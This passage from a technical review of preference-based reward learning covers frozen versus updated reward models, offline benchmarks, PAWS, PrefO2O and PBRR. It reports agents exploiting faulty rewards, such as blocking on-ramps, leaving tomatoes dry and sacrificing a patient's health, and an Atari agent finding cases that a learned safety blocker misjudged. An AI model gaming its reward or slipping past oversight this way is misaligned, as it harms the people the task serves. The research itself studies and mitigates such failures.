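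Besides new labels, the second stage includes a margin adjustment that matches the predicted share of unsafe episodes to the labeled share, and this calibration may account for part of the gain. Spending the same 2,000 queries on old episodes, with the same adjustment, would show whether labeling current behavior contributes to the gain.

This was also a mild test of freezing, because the recorded episodes probably covered the hazards better than clips of an untrained agent would. They came from an agent trained with a standard constrained algorithm, apparently on the true cost. A designer without the true cost would have to find such data elsewhere. Freezing is sometimes the only option because the agent cannot collect new experience during training. For such settings, *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost model and a policy entirely from stored recordings, some of them marked as undesirable.

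### Harm before the label

Online labeling has another drawback when the labels concern safety, because the agent may have to cause the harm before anyone can label it. In the shortcut example, suppose labelers review one episode in 50 and the model needs five labeled trips before it predicts enough cost. The robot would then drive through the hazard about 250 times, at a total true cost of 6,250. This hardly matters in a simulator, where all the experiments above took place. It could rule the method out on a real road, which is one reason to ask people about hypothetical behavior instead.

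A person can also stop an unsafe action before it happens. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame of an Atari game for four and a half hours and block any move that would lead to a catastrophe. They trained a classifier on the blocked and permitted moves, and it then permanently replaced the person. The classifier was a learned safety model frozen early in training, though it filtered actions instead of adding a cost with a multiplier. They deliberately set it to block too much rather than too little.

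In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, the frozen classifier blocked every attempt. It even worked on an agent that had been trained to seek out that area. It also blocked every catastrophe in Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The classifier cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behavior shifts, though they did not test this.

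Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent periodically forgot how bad the forbidden zone was and had to re-enter it to relearn. A cost signal can therefore be correct and still fail to prevent harm during training. Blocking avoids this problem, but Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would require years of human oversight in other Atari games.

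## Ways to keep a reward model usable with fewer new labels

To save people's time and avoid harm during training, some researchers label existing recordings instead of the agent's latest behavior, or keep the agent close to behavior that the labels already cover. Others start from a handwritten reward and collect new labels only to correct it. Reweighting old labels and averaging several reward models also need no new labels.

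### Tasks in which the reward hardly matters

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the environment during training. In offline preference learning, a labeler compares clips from these recordings. A reward model trained on the labels then scores every recorded step, and the agent learns from the scored recordings. Even if the labeler compares clips in several rounds, none of the clips show the new policy's behavior.

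A good result in this setting may say little about the reward model. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros or with the dataset's average reward, and trained agents on the altered data. Many agents did about as well as before. The table gives average returns over three runs:

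| Recorded behavior | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, random movement | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Medium maze, trips to random goals | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

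When every step earns the same reward, the learning algorithm has little basis for favoring one recorded action over another, so it mostly imitates the recordings. Imitation is enough if the recordings show competent behavior, which means a frozen reward model could look excellent on the medium-skill HalfCheetah data whatever it had learned. In the maze, the recorded trips lead to many different places, and the agent needs a reward to determine which one to go to.

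Shin and colleagues kept only tasks in which an agent trained without reward information did worse than one trained on the true reward by at least 20% of the gap between the true-reward result and the worst alternative. Five tasks qualified: two mazes, a highway merge, a kitchen task for a robot arm, and, narrowly, HalfCheetah with recordings of random movement.

### Few labels on varied recordings

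A synthetic labeler then compared clips in these five tasks. On the scale below, 100 is the result of offline training on the true reward and 0 is a random policy:

| Task | Random pairs | Pairs on which reward models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, random movement | 96 | 114 |
| Highway merge | 110 | 89 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 105 |

The mazes needed only 10 to 15 comparisons. They also provide the clearest evidence that the labels helped, because agents without reward information did badly there. In HalfCheetah, an agent given only zero rewards would already score 80 on this scale, and a robot that scores 114 barely moves forward. The paper's discussion says that choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice in all five tasks, but in the results, random choice did better on the highway merge. With three runs per setting, some of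 these differences may be due to chance.

The recordings did not have to show the finished behavior. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of a random controller moving a cart with a pole attached. The pole stayed upright for an average of 23 of the 200 steps. An agent trained offline on preferences for balancing kept it upright for 111. Training on preferences for fast counterclockwise spinning increased the time spent spinning that way from 72 steps to 190. In an open maze, one of the researchers taught an agent to circle counterclockwise, although no recording contained a full circle. Six volunteers later taught nearly the same behavior.

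A random controller swings the pole in every direction and sometimes holds it up by accident, so its recordings contain parts of all these behaviors. Random data seem to be enough if they include the events that matter, as in the runs by Opryshko and colleagues.

Offline training also helps keep a frozen reward model usable. The algorithms discourage actions unlike those in the recordings, which limits how far the agent can move into states where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. A frozen model that works in this setting may still fail when the agent explores freely.

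### Five thousand pairs and no updates

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained agents that could explore freely. Like Metz and colleagues, they drew 50-step clips from checkpoints of expert agents, so the clips ranged from beginners' behavior to experts'. A program compared 5,000 pairs of clips. The researchers trained the reward model on 4,000 pairs, used the rest for validation, and kept the model frozen while new agents trained on it.

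This comes close to the run with borrowed labels that would help separate the effect of label timing from that of coverage. However, the clips came from agents that had already mastered the task, so a designer with only an untrained agent would need another source of varied behavior.

*ResponseRank* mainly tests whether a reward model learns better if it also knows how strong each preference is. Ordinary labels leave this out, which was part of the difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge. Kaufmann and colleagues rank several comparisons by strength and fit the model to the ranking. Let s₁ be the predicted gap between the two clips in the stronger comparison and s₂ the gap in the weaker one. The probability of the observed ranking is

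$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

With s₁ = 1.7 and s₂ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.42. Swapping the two gaps lowers this to 0.17, although the preferred option still scores higher in each comparison. Training therefore favors larger gaps for stronger preferences. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

In the robot tasks, the true difference in reward supplied the strengths. The table gives the results without added noise, with standard deviations over five runs. Accuracy is the share of validation pairs that the reward model ranked correctly:

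| Task | Accuracy, choices only | Accuracy, with strength | Return, choices only | Return, with strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.5% | 99.8% | 5,084 ± 621 | 5,345 ± 312 |
| Swimmer | 94.8% | 97.9% | 21 ± 24 | 168 ± 145 |
| Walker2d | 99.6% | 100.0% | 2,532 ± 571 | 2,364 ± 1,183 |
| Highway merge | 84.5% | 84.3% | 11.6 ± 0.3 | 12.1 ± 0.2 |

The comparison includes neither agents trained on the true reward nor agents with online labels, so these returns don't show that 5,000 pairs are enough. They do show that a frozen model can rank nearly 95% of held-out pairs correctly and still produce an agent that swims poorly. When Kaufmann and colleagues added heavy noise, accuracy in Swimmer fell to 71%, but the average return of agents trained on choices alone rose to 59. The rise may be due to chance, because returns varied so much between runs, but accuracy was clearly a poor guide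 to how well the agents would do. Metz and colleagues had found the same problem in Ant.

People don't say exactly how strongly they prefer one option to another, so a designer has to infer it. On a set of human judgments of language-model answers, response times were useless for this. Agreement among four annotators worked better, and the reward model matched the usual method's score on an outside benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needed almost three times as many human judgments in total, because measuring agreement takes four judgments per pair and the usual method used one.

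### Labels on behavior that has not happened

People can also label behavior that no agent has carried out. ReQueST (Reddy et al., 2019) generates hypothetical behavior using a world model, which is trained to predict how the environment responds to actions. People label this behavior, and the reward model learns from the labels before the agent acts.

A world model in effect moves online labeling into a simulation. In the earlier example, a labeler could reject the delivery robot's simulated trips through the hazard before the robot took that route. Software can also search the world model for behavior that the reward model rates highly, so that labelers see likely exploits early.

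The approach depends on the world model's simulations being accurate. If the world model has never encountered the hazard, it may show a safe trip, and the labeler will approve it. Similarly, a world model fitted only to an untrained Pong player's games would not reliably show what happens after a scored point. Collecting the labels requires no real accidents, but training the world model still requires data on dangerous situations.

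### Judging whole clips instead of single steps

Some of the harm from a frozen reward model comes from how an agent uses it. Labels constrain the total reward of a clip, but the agent usually learns from the reward of each step. So the badly timed model in the Montezuma's Revenge key example could match the labels and still reward an agent for reaching for the key and pulling back.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, describe this as a distribution shift between training on clips and scoring single steps. It is separate from the shift that occurs when a policy reaches new states. Their network predicts the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy would normally do. Instead of using these predictions one by one, PAWS adds them up over a clip τ to get A(τ), and trains the policy to maximize

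$$\sum_{\tau}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right)\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action, and λ controls how strongly good clips dominate. This amounts to weighted imitation. If λ is 1, a clip with an advantage of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0.

A small λ can leave the policy imitating only a handful of clips. PAWS therefore sets λ to reach a chosen effective number of clips, calculated as

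$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

from the weights w. Four clips with weights of 7.4, 1, 1 and 1 count as about 1.9. In tests on three tasks, a small effective share of 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but with only 50 comparisons the policy had to stay closer to the recordings.

Taranovic and colleagues tested the method on ten robot-arm tasks. The recordings came in equal parts from four policies of different skill, and the best policy's action probabilities supplied the labels. The table gives the average success rate:

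| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46% | 57% |
| Weights for single steps | 40–44% | 63–67% |
| PAWS, weights for whole clips | 51–52% | 78% |

The ranges cover two network designs. With 50 comparisons, single-step weights did worse than plain imitation, so a poorly constrained model can be worse than having no model. In another test, the researchers trained the advantage network on 64-step clips and then shortened the clips used for the policy update. The success rate fell steadily, from 78% with 64-step clips to 64% with eight-step clips.

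Ten people also labeled 50 comparisons each for two tasks. In the door-opening task, PAWS succeeded in 82% to 86% of attempts, depending on the network, compared with 77% for the best competing method. In the button task, PAWS was at most two percentage points ahead.

PAWS would not have repaired the Atari reward models, because the badly timed model would still reward a clip that shows only the failed reach. The policy is safer mainly because it imitates recorded clips, so it can't produce a loop of failed reaches that isn't in any of them. For the same reason, it cannot find a much better strategy. Every step in a clip also gets the same weight, so if an excellent clip has a bad mistake in the middle, the policy learns the mistake too.

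*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also works with recordings. It trains several reward models, with a value estimate for each, and lowers the discount factor where the value estimates disagree most, so that predicted future rewards count for less. Suppose a reward model wrongly predicts a reward of 10 that is 50 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds about 6 to the value of an action now. With a factor of 0.9 at every step along the way, it would add only 0.05. Real rewards at that distance shrink equally, so the agent also becomes more short-sighted.

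OPRIDE also uses disagreement in value to choose which clips to show the labeler. It selects pairs for which the value estimates differ on how much better one clip is than the other. Two reward models may differ on a state that no good policy would visit, and resolving that difference wouldn't improve the agent. Yang and colleagues report strong results on robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries.

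### Labels borrowed from other tasks

A reward model can also keep changing without new human labels. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with preferences from related tasks, such as other jobs for a robot arm. People may prefer efficient movements and stable grasps in all of these tasks. The method uses these preferences to train both a reward model and a network that represents the difference between two clips in a way that carries over between tasks.

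Software pairs up clips of the agent's current behavior on the new task. A matching procedure finds comparisons from old tasks that play a similar role in the old data and transfers their labels to the new pairs, giving less weight to labels from doubtful matches. The reward model trains on these artificial labels, while the network that represents preferences stays frozen. Wang and colleagues report that the method performs as well as or better than preference learning with real human feedback on the new task.

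Online labeling usually provides both current clips and current human judgments. When a frozen network labels the clips instead, they are still current, but the judgments come from old tasks. If the new task depends on something people didn't have to consider in the old tasks, repeatedly refitting the reward model won't supply it. An error in the frozen network can also produce the same wrong label in every round.

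### Repairing a reward written by hand

Designers can often write a reward that is mostly right but has a fault that an agent can exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps such a reward and learns a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The correction g is a neural network that starts at zero.

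In each round, the agent trains on the corrected reward. A labeler then compares its behavior with that of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and PBRR trains the correction on all the comparisons so far. This is still online labeling, but it focuses the labels on faults that the current policy exploits.

The researchers tested it on four tasks with known faults:

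| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | Resulting behavior | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real policies |
| Insulin dosing | Puts low treatment costs first | Sacrifices the patient's health | Imitates a few expert demonstrations |
| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Automated cars block the on-ramp | Imitates human driving |
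| Tomato garden | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Never waters all the tomatoes | Waters only some tomatoes |

Each comparison covers two whole episodes, which last from 100 steps in the garden to 5,760 in the insulin task. A stochastic synthetic labeler supplies the preferences.

The loss for the correction has three parts. Let D⁺ be the comparisons that the original reward ranks correctly and D⁻ the ones it gets wrong. Writing g(τ) for the total correction over an episode, the loss is

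$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{D^+}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{D^-}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss. The D⁺ term penalizes changes where the original reward already agrees with the labeler. Where the original reward disagrees, the D⁻ term penalizes raising the preferred episode's reward, so training tends to lower the other episode's reward instead.

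In an example with invented numbers, the garden's original reward gives 3 to an episode spent at the sprinkler and 1 to an episode in which the reference policy waters a few tomatoes. The labeler prefers the watering episode. Lowering the sprinkler episode's reward by 4 or raising the watering episode's reward by 4 would put the watering episode 2 points ahead, so both changes give the same preference loss. However, raising the watering reward adds 16λ₂ to the total loss, while lowering the sprinkler reward adds nothing. Raising the watering reward also teaches the agent to copy a policy that leaves tomatoes dry. The researchers saw this happen when they used only the ordinary loss, which wrongly raised the reward for the reference policy's poor actions.

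This bias toward lowering rewards suits hand-written rewards that are too high. PBRR reduces λ₁ and λ₂ over time so that the correction can also raise rewards that are too low. PBRR still did better than the alternatives in the insulin task, where the original reward penalizes good treatment for its cost.

### When more online labels did not help

The paper compares PBRR with a version of the online method of Christiano and colleagues. The researchers added early data from the reference policy to that method to make it a stronger baseline. At the end of training, PBRR matched or beat this method and every other alternative in all four tasks, averaged over three runs. After two rounds, it was already well ahead in every task except traffic, where it matched the online method.

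The other methods were much less stable than PBRR in the garden, traffic and pandemic tasks. Their true return could fluctuate or fall as labels accumulated. The researchers attribute this to small changes in the reward, which can cause large changes in the policy. The instability occurred even though new labels kept arriving on the current policy's behavior, which qualifies the case for continual retraining.

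Suppose a reward model predicts 10.1 for one traffic strategy and 10.0 for another, while their true rewards are 8 and −20. If a refit lowers the better strategy's prediction by 0.2, the agent switches to the worse one and its true reward falls by 28, though the model's average error hardly changes. A later refit may switch the agent back, but nobody can tell from the predictions alone which round produced the good policy.

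Comparing whole episodes may have made this worse, because it is hard to tell from one label which of several hundred steps was at fault. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, and their online runs mostly did well. The whole-episode result still shows that collecting labels on current behavior does not guarantee steady improvement.

PBRR offers a limited guarantee against such swings. A policy that stays the same from one round to the next is at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, this is because the previous round's labels already include comparisons between the two. If the reference policy were better, those labels would favor it, the corrected reward would rank it higher, and training would produce a different policy. The proof assumes error-free labels on every pair of episodes, a correction that fits all of those labels, and training that always finds the best policy.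 The experiments used noisy labels and ordinary deep reinforcement learning, so the guarantee does not cover them.

The paper also analyzes a variant that sometimes compares two other policies to learn more about the reward. If the features that determine the true return are known, this variant's total regret provably grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The researchers did not run the variant on the four tasks because its calculations are impractical with neural networks.

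### Residual rewards and penalties for leaving familiar states

Cao and colleagues (2025) also add a learned correction to an existing reward. According to the repair paper, their residual reward model helped in robot-arm tasks. Their method uses the ordinary preference loss and no reference policy, and it compares episodes from the current policy where the model's predictions are most uncertain.

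This was not enough on the four faulty rewards, even after many comparisons. If every episode shows cars blocking the on-ramp, the labeler can only choose between blocked ramps. An episode of ordinary human driving shows what the agent should do instead. Even with PBRR's three-part loss, the residual method used labels less efficiently than PBRR, except in traffic, so both the loss and the comparisons with the reference policy mattered.

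PBRR did not need a good reference policy. It outperformed its reference policy in all four tasks, and it matched or beat the alternatives even with a randomly initialized one.

A different use of a reference policy needs no labels at all. The agent trains on a fixed reward and pays a penalty for departing from the reference policy's behavior:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\beta\,D(d_\pi,d_{\text{ref}})$$

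Here d_π and d_ref describe how often the two policies visit each state, D measures the difference between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the reward is reliable on the states that the reference policy visits, the penalty keeps the agent in states with reliable rewards.

Language-model training usually penalizes a policy for taking different actions from a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) found that a penalty based on the states the policy reaches often works better. For example, a driver who steers one degree further left than the reference at every step takes almost the same actions but soon leaves the road. This barely increases a penalty on actions but clearly increases one on states.

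PBRR did better than these penalties on the four tasks, whether the agent trained on the original reward or on one learned from preferences. The reference policies were too weak for the penalties to work well, since a large β limits how much the agent can improve on the reference and a small β still allows the exploit. PBRR uses the reference policy only to give the labeler something to compare with the agent's behavior, so the agent is free to move away from it.

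### Training new agents on repaired rewards

The researchers also trained new policies on the finished rewards with different random seeds and report that this worked reliably. Training for longer than during the repair gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but not in the insulin task.

The decline in the insulin task may have come from doses that no comparison had covered, since the policy labeled in each round of repair had been trained for a limited time. The task also has by far the longest episodes, so its labels give the least information about individual doses. Labeling the policy after the extra training and repairing the reward once more would show whether the method can correct the new fault or whether the fault returns each time training runs longer.
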